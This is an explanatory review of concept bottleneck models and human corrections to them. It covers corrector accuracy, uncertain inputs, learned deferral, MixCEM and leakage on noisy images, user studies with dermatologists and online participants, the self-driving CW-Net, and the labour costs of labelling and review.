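The simulated expert and the language model each answered about 80% of the questions correctly on the two sets without automated concepts. On these sets, the expert's corrections recovered 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections gave the CBM, while the language model's recovered 11%. With the true concepts, the language model's corrections lowered the CBM's accuracy.

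The difference came from knees, which needed correction more often than any other concept. The expert was right about them 80% of the time, but the language model's answers were no better than guesses. Its good answers were mostly about heads and mouths, which needed correction less often.

Skirzyński and colleagues confirmed this by swapping only the two correctors' answers about knees. When the software could correct one concept per robot, the expert had raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6% and the language model had lowered it to 83.9%. After the swap, the language model reached 88.5% and the expert 84.0%. Swapping the answers for any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

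A clinic that wants to automate corrections should measure the corrector's accuracy on the concepts the encoder gets wrong. For example, a program that identifies colours perfectly but labels streaks at random would score well overall, yet be useless to a skin classifier that makes errors only on streaks.

Even the expert's corrections lowered accuracy when there were too many of them. With the true concepts, the CBM's accuracy was 88.6% after at most one correction per robot, 86.6% after at most three and 86.0% after all seven. In most cases, the first correction was probably to the knees concept. Later corrections replaced values that the encoder had usually got right with answers that were wrong one time in five.

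Correcting a concept also has no effect if the concept's weight is zero. The researchers trained another CBM under the constraint that knees could not count against a robot being a Glorp, which a developer might impose if knees appear in both types. The constraint set the weight for knees to zero. Before corrections, this CBM was more accurate than the unconstrained one because it ignored a concept that its encoder could not predict reliably. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unconstrained CBM. A developer who compared the two without corrections would have picked the constrained CBM, even though the unconstrained one would be better for a clinic where people check the concepts.

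### People who are unsure

Real people correct some concepts more accurately than others. They also know that they are sometimes guessing, but most CBMs give them no way to say so. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) let people enter a probability instead of a yes or no.

In the skin classifier, a dermatologist who is 70% sure that a lesion has streaks could enter 0.7. For the lesion with predicted values (0.2, 0.9, 0.1), this raises the melanoma probability from 54% to 80%, whereas entering 1 would raise it to 90%. A weighted sum handles intermediate values like 0.7 easily, but more complicated predictors may not if every training label was 0 or 1.

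Collins and colleagues first simulated uncertainty in chest X-rays and in a task of adding handwritten digits. They softened the concept labels by an amount δ, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for random labels. Models trained on fully certain labels benefited much less from corrections even when δ was low, and the embedding model's performance dropped sharply at δ = 0.6. Training on moderately uncertain labels made the models more robust, but training on very uncertain ones harmed them.

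They then used the confidence ratings that online workers had given when they labelled the bird photographs: "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The researchers had to convert these words into numbers, and found that the number chosen for "probably" could change accuracy dramatically. It also mattered which answers they treated the worker as unsure about. A worker who labels a bill "probably" dagger-shaped may be unsure whether it is dagger-shaped or pointed but certain that it isn't rounded. Spreading the uncertainty over every possible shape made corrections substantially worse.

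To avoid this guesswork, the researchers asked 89 online participants for probabilities directly. Each participant looked at two birds and dragged bars to show how likely each option was in all 28 groups of concepts, which produced 4,984 sets of answers. Most participants' probabilities matched the reference labels reasonably well, but a few participants' were far off. On average, participants underestimated small probabilities and overestimated large ones. The most common values were 0 and 100, perhaps because rounding saves effort.

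The reference labels were averages for each species, which Collins and colleagues say are not definitive, so some of the recorded error reflects uncertainty about parts of the bird that are not visible in the photograph. The photographs were also harder than usual because the researchers chose about half of them from those the models had misclassified.

Concept embedding models performed badly when given these answers. Training on the older confidence ratings reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Even when an idealised rule picked the most helpful concept at each step, some people's answers changed a correct species prediction to a wrong one.

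### Learning when to ask

If both the encoder and the expert make mistakes, the software should ask the expert only where the expert is more likely to be right. A model can learn to make this choice, which researchers call learning to defer. A common method gives the model three possible outputs for a concept, "present", "absent" and "defer", with probabilities that add up to 1. For each training example, it minimises

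L = −log p(correct answer) − e × log p(defer)

where e is 1 if the expert answered that example correctly and 0 if not. Over many similar examples, the probabilities settle in proportion to how often each choice is right.

Suppose an expert is right about knees 80% of the time, and the picture doesn't show whether knees are present, so "present" and "absent" are each right half of the time. The proportions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 28%, 28% and 44%, and the model defers to the expert because that option has the highest probability. If 95% of similar pictures show a round head, the proportions for that concept are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.8, and the model keeps its own answer. On the robots, this policy would defer to the expert on knees and keep the model's own predictions for the concepts it detects well.

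*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) applies learned deferral to CBMs whose experts can be wrong. The experiments include one expert for the concepts and another for the final task. In a clinic, this would be like asking a dermatologist only whether a lesion has a veil in one case and handing over the entire diagnosis in another.

Learned deferral needs more data than ordinary concept training. Developers need the expert's answers for a set of examples, and correct labels to check them against. Machine-made labels would be a poor substitute, because the model would learn to defer wherever the expert tends to agree with the machine. A model that has learned one dermatologist's weak points could also defer at the wrong moments when a colleague takes over.

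### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Corrections should be especially valuable when an image is unlike the training data, because a person can often recognise a veil in a grainy photograph when the encoder can't. But Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that models with side channels or concept vectors respond badly to corrections on such images.

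Once a person has corrected every concept in a plain CBM, the predictor receives the same concept values whether the photograph was clean or noisy. In a concept embedding model, the vector for a corrected concept still depends on the image. Suppose the "present" vector for a veil is usually close to (3, 1), and noise turns it into (9, −6). When the dermatologist correctly confirms the veil, the predictor still receives (9, −6), which is unlike the vectors it was trained on. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. In their experiments, the embedding model remained significantly less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones even after they had corrected every concept.

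Their solution, MixCEM, splits each vector into a part that is the same for every image, v̄, and an addition that depends on the image, r(x). For the "present" vector,

v⁺ = v̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) r⁺(x)

H(p), the entropy of the encoder's probability p, is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Suppose v̄⁺ is (3, 1) and the noisy addition is (6, −7). When p is 0.5, the model removes the addition completely, so a correction supplies (3, 1). The model keeps 53% of the addition when p is 0.9 and 92% when p is 0.99. Training also includes a loss for predicting the task from only the fixed vectors and the true concept labels, so that the predictor still works without the additions.

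In a test on birds with a random quarter of the usual concepts, MixCEM identified the species correctly in 74.5% of clean images without corrections, compared with 74.4% for the embedding model and 56.5% for a plain CBM. Corrupting 5% of the pixels reduced MixCEM to 29.7% and the embedding model to 24.1%, so neither was robust before corrections. Corrections then helped MixCEM more. On noisy pictures of animals with a tenth of the concepts, its reported improvements were up to about 48% over the embedding model and 41% over that model's intervention-aware version. MixCEM had similar advantages on blurred, shrunken and distorted images.

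Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also checked whether corrected models did at least as well as a predictor that used only the corrected concepts, not the image. MixCEM usually did, but it did worse on a set of everyday objects and, briefly, on the celebrity faces. They attribute this to noisy concept labels, which came from CLIP for the objects and from subjective human judgements for the faces.

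MixCEM depends on the encoder being unsure about unfamiliar images. If a new camera produced a pattern that looked exactly like streaks, the encoder could give "streaks" a probability of 0.99, and nearly all of the image-specific addition would reach the predictor. The researchers also point out that if an image is too degraded for even the expert to recognise a concept, nobody can correct that concept, and harmful information may still reach the predictor.

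### From robots to real photographs

The robot experiments show that particular faults are enough to stop corrections from improving predictions, but not how common those faults are in hospitals. Skirzyński and colleagues expect a result to carry over to real tasks that share its underlying mechanism, but warn that their simplified tasks may overestimate accuracy on real data.

They checked the result for machine-made labels on two real datasets. The first was Derm7pt, the melanoma dataset in which clinicians had labelled seven concepts. The second contained about 1,400 photographs of 25 bird species, with each photograph's original labels instead of majority votes. In both cases, the corrections came from the human labels.

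| Dataset and training labels | Before | At most one concept corrected | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, human labels | 69.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Melanoma, machine-made labels | 69.7% | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| Birds, human labels | 39.6% | 43.6% | 70.6% |
| Birds, machine-made labels | 84.8% | 83.6% | 44.5% |

The two melanoma models performed almost equally well before corrections and differed by 15 points after them. On the bird dataset, the machine-labelled model was more than twice as accurate as the other before corrections but far less accurate after them, so machine-made labels are a sensible choice there for a developer who expects no corrections. The exact gaps are unreliable because the bird results come from a single training run and the two kinds of model differ in design as well as labels. The direction still matches the robot results on both datasets.

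Accurate labels matter here mainly because the predictor learns from them. The robots' encoder never learned to detect knees, yet correcting knees helped most, because the CBM's predictor had learned from true labels how much knees count. MixCEM supports the same explanation, since it still responded well to corrections when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues removed the loss that trains its concept predictions, as long as they kept the loss that trains the predictor on true concept labels. People can correct the mistakes of an encoder that detects a concept poorly, but a predictor that has learned the wrong meaning for "veil" will misuse a correct answer.

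The person making corrections also has to mean the same thing by a concept as the people who labelled the training data. The melanoma test used the same clinicians' labels for training and for corrections, so the corrections always matched the training data on what counts as a veil. A dermatologist at another hospital might apply a stricter standard, and her corrections would then fit the learned weights less well.

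A hospital needs only photographs and their known diagnoses to run the own-answers test on a classifier. If accuracy falls, corrections might still help, as they did for the embedding model with the true robot concepts. The hospital would then need dermatologists to label a sample of lesions to test real corrections before anyone relied on them.

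## What people do with concept explanations in experiments

Real users may behave differently from simulated experts. A dermatologist may ignore the concept list, change a correct value, or fix a wrong one and still overrule the diagnosis. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, measured what people do in two online studies with 705 participants.

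### Two tasks and four kinds of help

In one study, participants classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they classified ten photographs as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows, two similar-looking species. The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups:

- no help
- the label predicted by a CBM
- the label and the concepts the CBM had detected
- the label and concepts that the participant could edit

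Each CBM used only six concepts, to limit participants' mental effort. They included "time pressure" and "reply request" for the emails and "striped chest" and "white throat" for the birds. Every participant saw eight items that the CBM classified correctly and two that it got wrong, so someone who always followed its label would have scored 80%. Participants received no feedback on their accuracy during the task, but the five most accurate people in each group received a £5 bonus.

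The screen showed each concept as a box, blue if the CBM had detected it and grey if not. Clicking a box reversed the value and updated the label. If the encoder gave "striped chest" −0.5, on a scale from −1 (absent) to 1 (present), a click changed the value to 1 and a second click restored −0.5. Participants could therefore reverse a value but not confirm it, for example by changing −0.5 to −1. The boxes also did not show how strongly the CBM had detected each concept, so two emails with identical boxes could get different labels. The instructions included a warning about this.

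The table shows how often participants' own final answers were right.

| Help | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In the email study, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, and the three didn't differ significantly from one another. In the bird study, both concept groups did significantly better than the group without help, but the label-only group did not. The label-only group didn't differ significantly from the concept groups either, so the bird study doesn't show that concepts are better than a label alone. Letting people edit the concepts barely changed the average in either study.

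The concept groups scored only two or three percentage points above the 80% they would have got by always accepting the label. They could have gained much more, since the bird predictor classified all 59 test photographs correctly when Bogani and colleagues gave it the recorded concepts. The email predictor reached 93% in the same kind of test.

Seeing the concepts did help people notice some of the CBM's mistakes. On emails that the CBM had misclassified, the label-only group was right 55% of the time and the group that could read the concepts 68%, which was just significant (p = 0.047). The group that could edit the concepts wasn't significantly better than the label-only group on these emails. With birds, the significant gains were on photographs that the CBM had classified correctly, where people without help scored 74%, the label-only group 85%, the group that could read the concepts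 90% and the group that could edit them 89%.

### Which concepts people changed

Participants who could edit concepts saw 60 values each and made, on average, about seven changes in the email study and ten in the bird study. They were more likely to change a value if it was wrong. They changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the correct ones in the email study, and 33% and 5% in the bird study. Still, they left most of the CBM's concept errors uncorrected, partly because 31 of 87 people in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study never changed anything.

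On the birds, participants were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they hadn't. On the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. One likely reason for the difference between the two tasks is that the email concepts were vaguer. When two of the researchers independently annotated the items, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. Someone who switches off "operational tone" may have a different idea of what the term means.

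People were also more confident about the emails, so they had less reason to consult the concepts. They gave the highest possible confidence rating for 25% of their email answers, compared with 12% of their bird answers. Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs help most when users are unsure of the answer but can easily recognise the concepts. This is plausible, but the two tasks differed in both respects, and one used text while the other used pictures, so the studies don't show which of these differences caused the results.

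The concept names also did not always match what the encoder had learned, because the researchers had renamed some of them to make them easier to understand. "Brown crown" became "crested head", which the instructions defined as a small tuft of feathers, and a concept about the colour of the nape became one about the eyebrow. A participant who correctly saw no tuft might switch off a value that the encoder had learned from the crown's colour. This mismatch may have reduced the benefit of editing.

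### Leaving out people who never edited

Bogani and colleagues also compared the groups after removing the 30 people in the bird study who never edited a concept. The editing group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). Their claim that interactive CBMs can outperform a system that gives only a label depends on this comparison.

People chose whether to edit, which can make the comparison between groups misleading. Suppose a third of every group are careless and get 70% of the answers right, while everyone else gets 85%, whatever help they receive. Every group then averages 80%. If the researchers remove the careless people from the editing group alone, that group leads by five points even though editing did nothing. The label-only group had no boxes to click, so nobody could identify the people in it who wouldn't have edited.

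The researchers acknowledge this self-selection but doubt that it explains the whole result, because removing non-users didn't produce a comparable improvement with emails. Their tables do show some improvement, measured by the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). With emails, the editing group's odds were about 1.15 times the label-only group's before non-users were removed and 1.4 times afterwards. With birds, the ratio rose from about 1.4 to 1.9. Even without the non-users, people who edited bird concepts weren't significantly more accurate than people who could only read them.

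The exclusions in the bird study also affect the comparison with the group that had no help. The researchers excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and two-thirds of those who failed were in the group without help. The people who remained in that group were probably more attentive than average, which would make the CBM's help look less useful than it was. To fill the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, but the results were the same when they analysed only those 400.

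### Trust in the model

After the task, participants who had used a CBM rated their trust in it on eight questions. The three groups didn't differ significantly on the overall score or on any single question. With non-users removed, people who had edited concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice, with medians of 4 versus 5 for birds and 3.5 versus 4 for emails on a seven-point scale. With a model that is wrong one time in five, less trust isn't necessarily a bad outcome.

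Compared with having no help, editing made people more confident in their own answers on the birds but not on the emails.

Bogani and colleagues also examined cases where the CBM classified a bird correctly but got some of its concepts wrong. Each additional error reduced the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 28% among people who could only read the concepts, with no such drop among people who could edit them. Someone who can only read the concepts may begin to doubt the label after seeing "white throat" marked absent on a white-throated bird, while someone who can edit them can fix the value and see whether the label changes. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but neither trend was significant alone, and no photograph had more than two concept errors.

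### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested a CBM with 12 doctors and trainees who had expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The CBM used 22 concepts from SkinCon and was right about seven of the ten. Participants could adjust each concept with a slider, and half the participants also saw heat maps.

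Seven of the 12 doctors moved at least one slider. They made 93 changes, 14 of which altered the CBM's diagnosis. The researchers counted a change as a correction if the doctor moved that slider only once for the photograph and set it close to 0 or 1. About half of the changes were corrections by this definition, and the rest looked more like experiments to see how the diagnosis would respond. Doctors who made changes were right 78.6% of the time and those who made none 78.0%, but a study with 12 people could detect only a very large difference.

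Furby and colleagues report that doctors trusted the CBM too much when they didn't intervene, because the doctors agreed with it 81.8% of the time although it was only 70% accurate. The 81.8% is 72 of the 88 diagnoses made without touching a slider, and doctors have little reason to touch a slider when they already agree. The CBM may also have been more accurate in those cases. In the other 32 diagnoses, doctors agreed with the CBM's original answer 65.6% of the time and with its final answer equally often. The paper's figure of 78.1% counts agreement with any answer the CBM gave along the way, so trying more settings can raise it but not lower it.

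In their second study, 104 people played blackjack while a CBM suggested moves. Its concepts included the dealer's first card and the total value of the player's cards. The researchers compared an accurate CBM, which chose the best move 98.9% of the time, with one that did so 81.3% of the time. The table shows how often the players themselves chose the best move. It leaves out the groups that also saw heat maps.

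| Help | Accurate CBM | Less accurate CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, player made changes | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Editable concepts, player made none | 86.6% | 75.7% |

Players who saw the concepts were significantly more accurate than those who saw the move alone, while making changes did not have a significant effect. Changes seemed more useful with the less accurate CBM, which had more errors to correct. But only 13 players per CBM received each kind of help, and players in the last two rows were grouped by whether they chose to edit.

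People's changes usually made the concept values more accurate, except with the accurate blackjack CBM, but they improved the CBM's own output only with the less accurate blackjack CBM. Furby and colleagues suggest that people and CBMs give importance to different concepts. Players also made some changes to see what would happen, rather than to improve the answer.

Bogani and colleagues point out that the sliders made yes-or-no facts confusing. The dealer's card is either worth ten or not, so it's unclear what a value of 0.6 would mean. They also note that the dermatology study can't show whether the concepts helped, because no group of doctors worked without the CBM or saw only its diagnosis.

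### Concepts as lessons

Reading concepts can also help people learn a task. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) explained the moves of programs that played Connect 4 and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. In Connect 4, for example, a person might read that a column is recommended because it gives control of the centre and creates a row of three. They required every concept to relate to winning, so in chess "king safety" would qualify but "knight in A4" would not.

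Their software converts moves and explanations into vectors, then shows the explanation closest to the move. Training minimises the average of

(distance between the two vectors − y)²

where y is 0 if the explanation fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. The developers decided which explanations fit by using expert knowledge of the game. The software can therefore give a good reason for a move that the program chose for some other reason. The same concepts also earned the program extra rewards during its training, which makes them more likely to have influenced its moves but doesn't guarantee it.

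Das and colleagues report that the explanations significantly improved people's play. According to Bogani and colleagues, participants played once alone, then with explanations, then alone again, and the researchers measured how much they improved from the first solo game to the second. The result suggests that concepts can teach people something they still use after the explanations stop. It doesn't show how well people decide while they are seeing an explanation. With 15 participants per condition, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

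### Reading the concepts of a self-driving car

Kenny and colleagues, from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional, tested concepts that people could read but not correct. Their system, CW-Net (*Nature*, September 2026), adds a concept layer to the middle of the neural network that plans a car's path. A screen shows concepts such as "close to cyclist" while the car is moving.

*System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (MIT News) reports that the researchers trained the concept layer on 130 million driving scenes, each with several concept labels. Entering just one label per scene, at five seconds each, would take a person about 90 years of full-time work. The researchers also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) reports a difference in driving performance of less than 1% in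 a comparison with leading driving algorithms. He says that the final part of the planner acts only on the concepts. The explanation therefore applies to the planner that drives the car, which includes the added layer.

In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. Although the concept didn't match the road, it correctly explained the planner's behavior, so the researchers knew what to fix.

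In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner was responsible. CW-Net showed that the planner wasn't taking the cyclist into account. The planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency system had applied the brakes. Tomov reports that the driver became more careful around the cyclist after noticing this.

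MIT News reports that the explanations helped the safety driver predict the car's behaviour in surprising situations. In larger online studies, the explanations also significantly improved the predictions of non-experts who watched simulations based on real driving in Las Vegas. Better predictions could help a driver brake earlier, but they don't show that drivers would brake in time.

Tomov, who works for Motional and helped to develop CW-Net, says that the team used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps. A planner with fewer faults would surprise people less often, so the explanations might help less. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports further limits from the researchers' project page. The team had tested only a few scenarios and one type of planner, drivers needed time to interpret the displayed probabilities, and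 a commercial version would have to avoid distracting drivers.

### When to let people edit

Reading concepts is better than editing them when there is no time to edit. A driver who sees that the planner has missed a cyclist should brake rather than correct a concept. Reading is also enough for an engineer who wants to find a recurring fault, since correcting one case would leave the fault in place. If a CBM was trained on machine-made labels, reading avoids the risk that a correct edit will make its answer worse. A wrong concept can still mislead readers, though, as the bird study suggests.

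Editing concepts can help more when the model often gets them wrong and the user can easily see the right values. The sparrow task came closest to this, since participants could check for a white throat without knowing the species. A dermatologist who is unsure about a diagnosis but can clearly see streaks is in a similar position.

Users may also know a concept's correct value because the concept describes them. Furby and colleagues cite a 2023 system that recommended documents based on concepts representing the user's interests. When people edited these concepts, the recommendations became 20–47% more accurate. They also cite an image-labelling study in which interaction did not improve scores. People who could direct the model to parts of a picture scored 72.7%, compared with 73.6% for people who saw fixed predictions.

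Even in suitable tasks, many people don't edit concepts unprompted. About a third of Bogani and colleagues' participants never made an edit, and neither did five of Furby and colleagues' 12 doctors or 29 of the 52 blackjack players who had the option. These participants had to find a doubtful concept themselves and decide to change it. The simulated experts in earlier research had an easier job, because the software chose the concept and they always supplied its value. A direct question such as "Is the throat white?" might get an answer from someone who would never click a box, but neither team tested this.

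## Effort over a system's working life

Even a direct question needs someone to answer it, and new cases keep arriving for as long as the system runs. Labelling takes most of its time before the first patient arrives. With n training examples and m concepts,

labelling time = n × m × time per label

correction time = cases × share reviewed × concepts checked per reviewed case × time per check

Derm7pt, the melanoma dataset, has 2,022 images and seven concepts, so labelling it fully takes 14,154 judgements. Suppose a clinic uses a CBM trained on those labels, a dermatologist checks two concepts for every lesion, and each check takes as long as a label. Checking will have taken as much effort as labelling after 7,077 lesions (14,154 / 2), or after 35,385 if she reviews only one lesion in five. A clinic that sees 5,000 lesions a year would reach these totals in 17 months and seven years respectively.

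This is illustrative arithmetic, not a measurement, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table assumes five seconds per judgement.

| Assumptions | Lesions until checking matches labelling |
|---|---|
| Two checks on every lesion | 7,077 |
| Two checks on one lesion in five | 35,385 |
| All seven concepts checked on every lesion | 2,022 |
| Two checks on every lesion, plus 30 seconds to open each case | 1,769 |
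| Two checks on every lesion, three people label each training image | 21,231 |

The 30 seconds matter because a labeller works through images in a steady stream, while a dermatologist has to interrupt her work and find the right patient. The number of clinics sharing a model also matters, because they need only one set of labels. Fifty clinics would together reach 7,077 lesions after about 142 each.

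It's also unclear what counts as a check. Participants in Bogani and colleagues' study changed 9.6 concept values per ten birds, or about one per bird. At that rate, the number of changes would equal the number of labels in Derm7pt after about 14,700 cases. But each participant had six values on the screen and had to look at a value to decide whether to change it. If all six count as checks, the number of checks would reach the same total after 2,359 cases.

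### Corrections come on top of labels

The break-even point shows when one cost overtakes the other. It doesn't tell a hospital which of the two to choose, because a CBM's corrections need a concept layer that developers have already trained. The total is

total time = labelling time + correction time

Correcting models trained on machine-made labels often made the models' answers worse, though such labels seem to avoid the first term. A hospital could also drop the encoder and have a dermatologist enter all seven values for every lesion, but someone would still have to supply the predictor's weights.

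Once the hospital has paid for a model, it is more useful to know how much each check adds. Corrections based on Derm7pt's human labels raised the accuracy of Skirzyński and colleagues' CBM from 69.0% to 73.6% with at most two per lesion, and to 83.8% with at most five. For 100 lesions, up to 200 checks gave 4.6 more correct diagnoses, which is at most about 43 checks for each, or 34 with the higher limit. At five seconds a check, each additional correct diagnosis takes less than four minutes of a dermatologist's time. This estimate excludes the time to open each case and assumes that the dermatologist always agrees with the clinicians who labelled the dataset.

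Checking concept values helps much less on some tasks. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) tested a CBM for cancer images with 10% of the concept annotation, and replaced every wrong concept value with the correct one. The area under the ROC curve for the diagnosis rose by 0.139 for lung nodules, 0.034 for calcifications and only 0.011 for masses. The paper acknowledges that this test assumes somebody already knows which values are wrong. To find them, a radiologist would have to check the correct values as well.

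Storing corrections can reduce later labelling, because each correction is a concept label for a new image. Two checks on each of 5,000 lesions a year would produce 10,000 labels. The sample would be uneven, though, with few labels for cases the software scores with high confidence.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Developers can control the share of cases that people review. In *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024), a CBM withholds its answer whenever the probability lies between τ and 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, the skin classifier would give a diagnosis at a probability of 92% but not at 54%. If its probabilities are well calibrated, at least 90% of the diagnoses it gives will be right. For the withheld cases, a person confirms selected concepts, and the classifier gives a diagnosis if the new probability falls outside the range from τ to 1 −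 τ.

On a melanoma task built from Derm7pt, with τ = 0.1, the system answered 14.3% of cases alone. After simulated human confirmations with a budget of 20%, it answered 72.9%. Judging from these percentages, the test set probably had only about 70 lesions. On a related skin-cancer task with a stricter τ of 0.05, the system answered no cases even after the confirmations.

### Work saved on Sudoku boards

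Skirzyński and colleagues adapted this method to a task in which human work is easy to count. A model classifies a picture of a completed Sudoku as valid or invalid. The 27 concepts are the rules that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. A board is valid only if it satisfies all 27.

The researchers generated 1,000 boards, half of them valid, with printed starting digits, handwritten answers and small pencil marks in some cells. They drew each board at 50 pixels per cell, where the handwriting is legible, and at 10, where it is hard to read. They set the band of uncertain probabilities so that the model would be correct on 99% of the boards it decided. For each board inside the band, a simulated person checked one rule at a time, starting with the rule expected to change the probability most. Checking stopped when the model could decide,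 when no remaining rule would change the probability, or when the person reached a set limit.

The measure of success is

work saved = share of boards the model decides − average share of rules a person checks

Suppose the model decides 80 of 100 boards alone. A person checks three of the 27 rules on each of the other 20, which lets the model decide eight more. The model has now decided 88% of the boards, and the person has checked 20% × 3/27 = 2.2% of the rules across all 100 boards, so the work saved is 88% − 2.2% = 85.8%.

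The table gives the results for a plain CBM.

| Pixels per cell | Most rules checked per uncertain board | Boards decided | Rules checked | Work saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 79.8% | 0% | 79.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 81.8% | 0.8% | 81.0% |
| 50 | 3 | 84.0% | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| 50 | 27 | 88.5% | 14.0% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 0 | 58.8% | 0% | 58.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 64.7% | 1.5% | 63.2% |
| 10 | 3 | 70.6% | 4.0% | 66.6% |
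| 10 | 27 | 88.5% | 21.9% | 66.6% |

An ordinary network without concepts was rarely confident enough to decide, so it saved only 2.6% of the work at 50 pixels and 4.3% at 10.

At 50 pixels, letting the person check up to 27 rules instead of three let the CBM decide another 4.5% of the boards, but the person had to check another 11.9% of the rules. The first few checks settle the easy cases, but many of the remaining boards stay uncertain however many rules the person checks. An invalid board breaks at least two rules, but in the CBM's weighted sum the 25 passed rules outweighed two broken ones, so boards with exactly two broken rules still got an 89% chance of being valid. As a result, about 42% of the uncertain boards stayed undecided even with the true value of every rule.

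The concept embedding model's predictor was better at recognising boards with only a few broken rules, and only 12% of its uncertain boards stayed undecided. At 50 pixels, its work saved rose from 72.5% with no checks to 86.1% with unlimited checks. Developers who know the rule can also write it into the predictor instead of training one, so that a single confirmed failure is enough to decide the board.

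The measure is somewhat unfair to the CBM. Someone who has checked all 27 rules knows whether the board is valid, but the formula counts the board as undecided and subtracts all the effort spent on the checks, as if a person then had to start again. This would be less unfair in medicine, because a dermatologist who has confirmed all seven concepts may still not know the diagnosis. The drop at 50 pixels is also uncertain, since the 74.5% has a standard error of 11.9 percentage points.

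The loss from blurry pictures is clearer. The CBM judged individual rules correctly 97.5% of the time at 50 pixels and 92.3% at 10. Each board has 27 rules, so this small drop raised the share of boards with at least one mistake from 25% to 59%.

The required accuracy also has a large effect on how much work is saved. When the researchers lowered the target from 99% to 90%, the CBM saved 99.4% of the work at 50 pixels and 94.5% at 10, without any checks. At targets of 90% and 95%, allowing unlimited checks always saved at least as much work as a limit of three. A clinic could try different limits on stored cases before it starts using a model. Skirzyński and colleagues did this with a separate set of boards, and the limits they chose came within about half a percentage point of the best possible result.

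### Who has to be there, and how quickly

Labelling and correcting may need the same expertise, but labellers can work whenever they have time and ask a colleague about a difficult image, while corrections need somebody on duty. That person doesn't always have to be the most senior. In Chauhan and colleagues' chest X-ray data, a nurse or physician can identify some findings that a non-expert would miss, such as an enlarged heart. A hospital could send each question to the least specialised person able to answer it, but would then have to keep several people available.

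The number of reviewers needed depends on how fast cases arrive. Suppose a screening programme processes 1,000 images an hour, sends one in five to a person, and each review takes 40 seconds. That creates 2.2 hours of work every hour, so the programme needs at least three reviewers at all times. The clinic with 5,000 lesions a year would have about four reviews a day, which take less than three minutes in total.

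In some systems, a person can answer the questions later. Joren and colleagues' procedure, for example, selects concepts across a whole batch of uncertain cases, so nobody has to supervise the model as it runs. This would suit X-rays that a radiologist reads the next morning, but not a self-driving car or a patient who is waiting in the room for a result.

The reviewer must also be able to see the concept. Bogani and colleagues chose bird photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and verified the labels by hand, but a clinic has to work with whatever photographs it gets. One remedy is to show the reviewer a larger picture than the model receives, as in the robot experiments. A hospital that shrinks images to save computing would need to keep the originals and show them to the reviewer. If a concept is visible only through a magnifying instrument, the reviewer has to be with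 the patient.

### When the task or the patients change

Most labelling is done only once, but changes in medicine and patients can require more. If dermatologists decide that a ragged border matters, adding it to Derm7pt takes 2,022 new labels. Corrections can't supply the missing concept. Adding a new diagnosis based on the same seven concepts takes less work because the old concept labels remain valid, so developers need only new task labels and a new predictor.

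New patients or a new camera can make the encoder less accurate without anyone noticing. Corrections may make up for this at first, but more cases will need review. However, the software uses its own probabilities to choose cases for review, and Joren and colleagues' accuracy guarantee holds only while those probabilities are calibrated. If the encoder becomes confident in wrong predictions, the software won't send them to the reviewer. To catch this, dermatologists could label a random sample of new lesions every year. Labelling seven concepts in each of 200 lesions would take 1,400 judgements, about a tenth of the original effort.

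Joren and colleagues also warn that withholding uncertain answers may widen differences between groups of patients. People with a skin tone that is rare in the training data might wait for human review more often than others, or receive less accurate automatic diagnoses.

Some maintenance can be automatic. Knab and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Choi and colleagues that detects a change in the incoming data and adapts both the linear predictor and the concept set. Retuning the order of questions also takes fairly little effort, because Chauhan and colleagues' rule needs only a small labelled set. Neither method checks whether a hospital's dermatologists would still agree with labels from ten years ago.

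### Use outside research

Evidence from routine use is scarce. Koh and colleagues, Chauhan and colleagues, and Furby and colleagues all tested medical CBMs on stored images, and *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* leaves testing in radiologists' normal workflow to future work. None of these papers follows a CBM through months of patient care. Hospitals and companies may well use such models without publishing the results.

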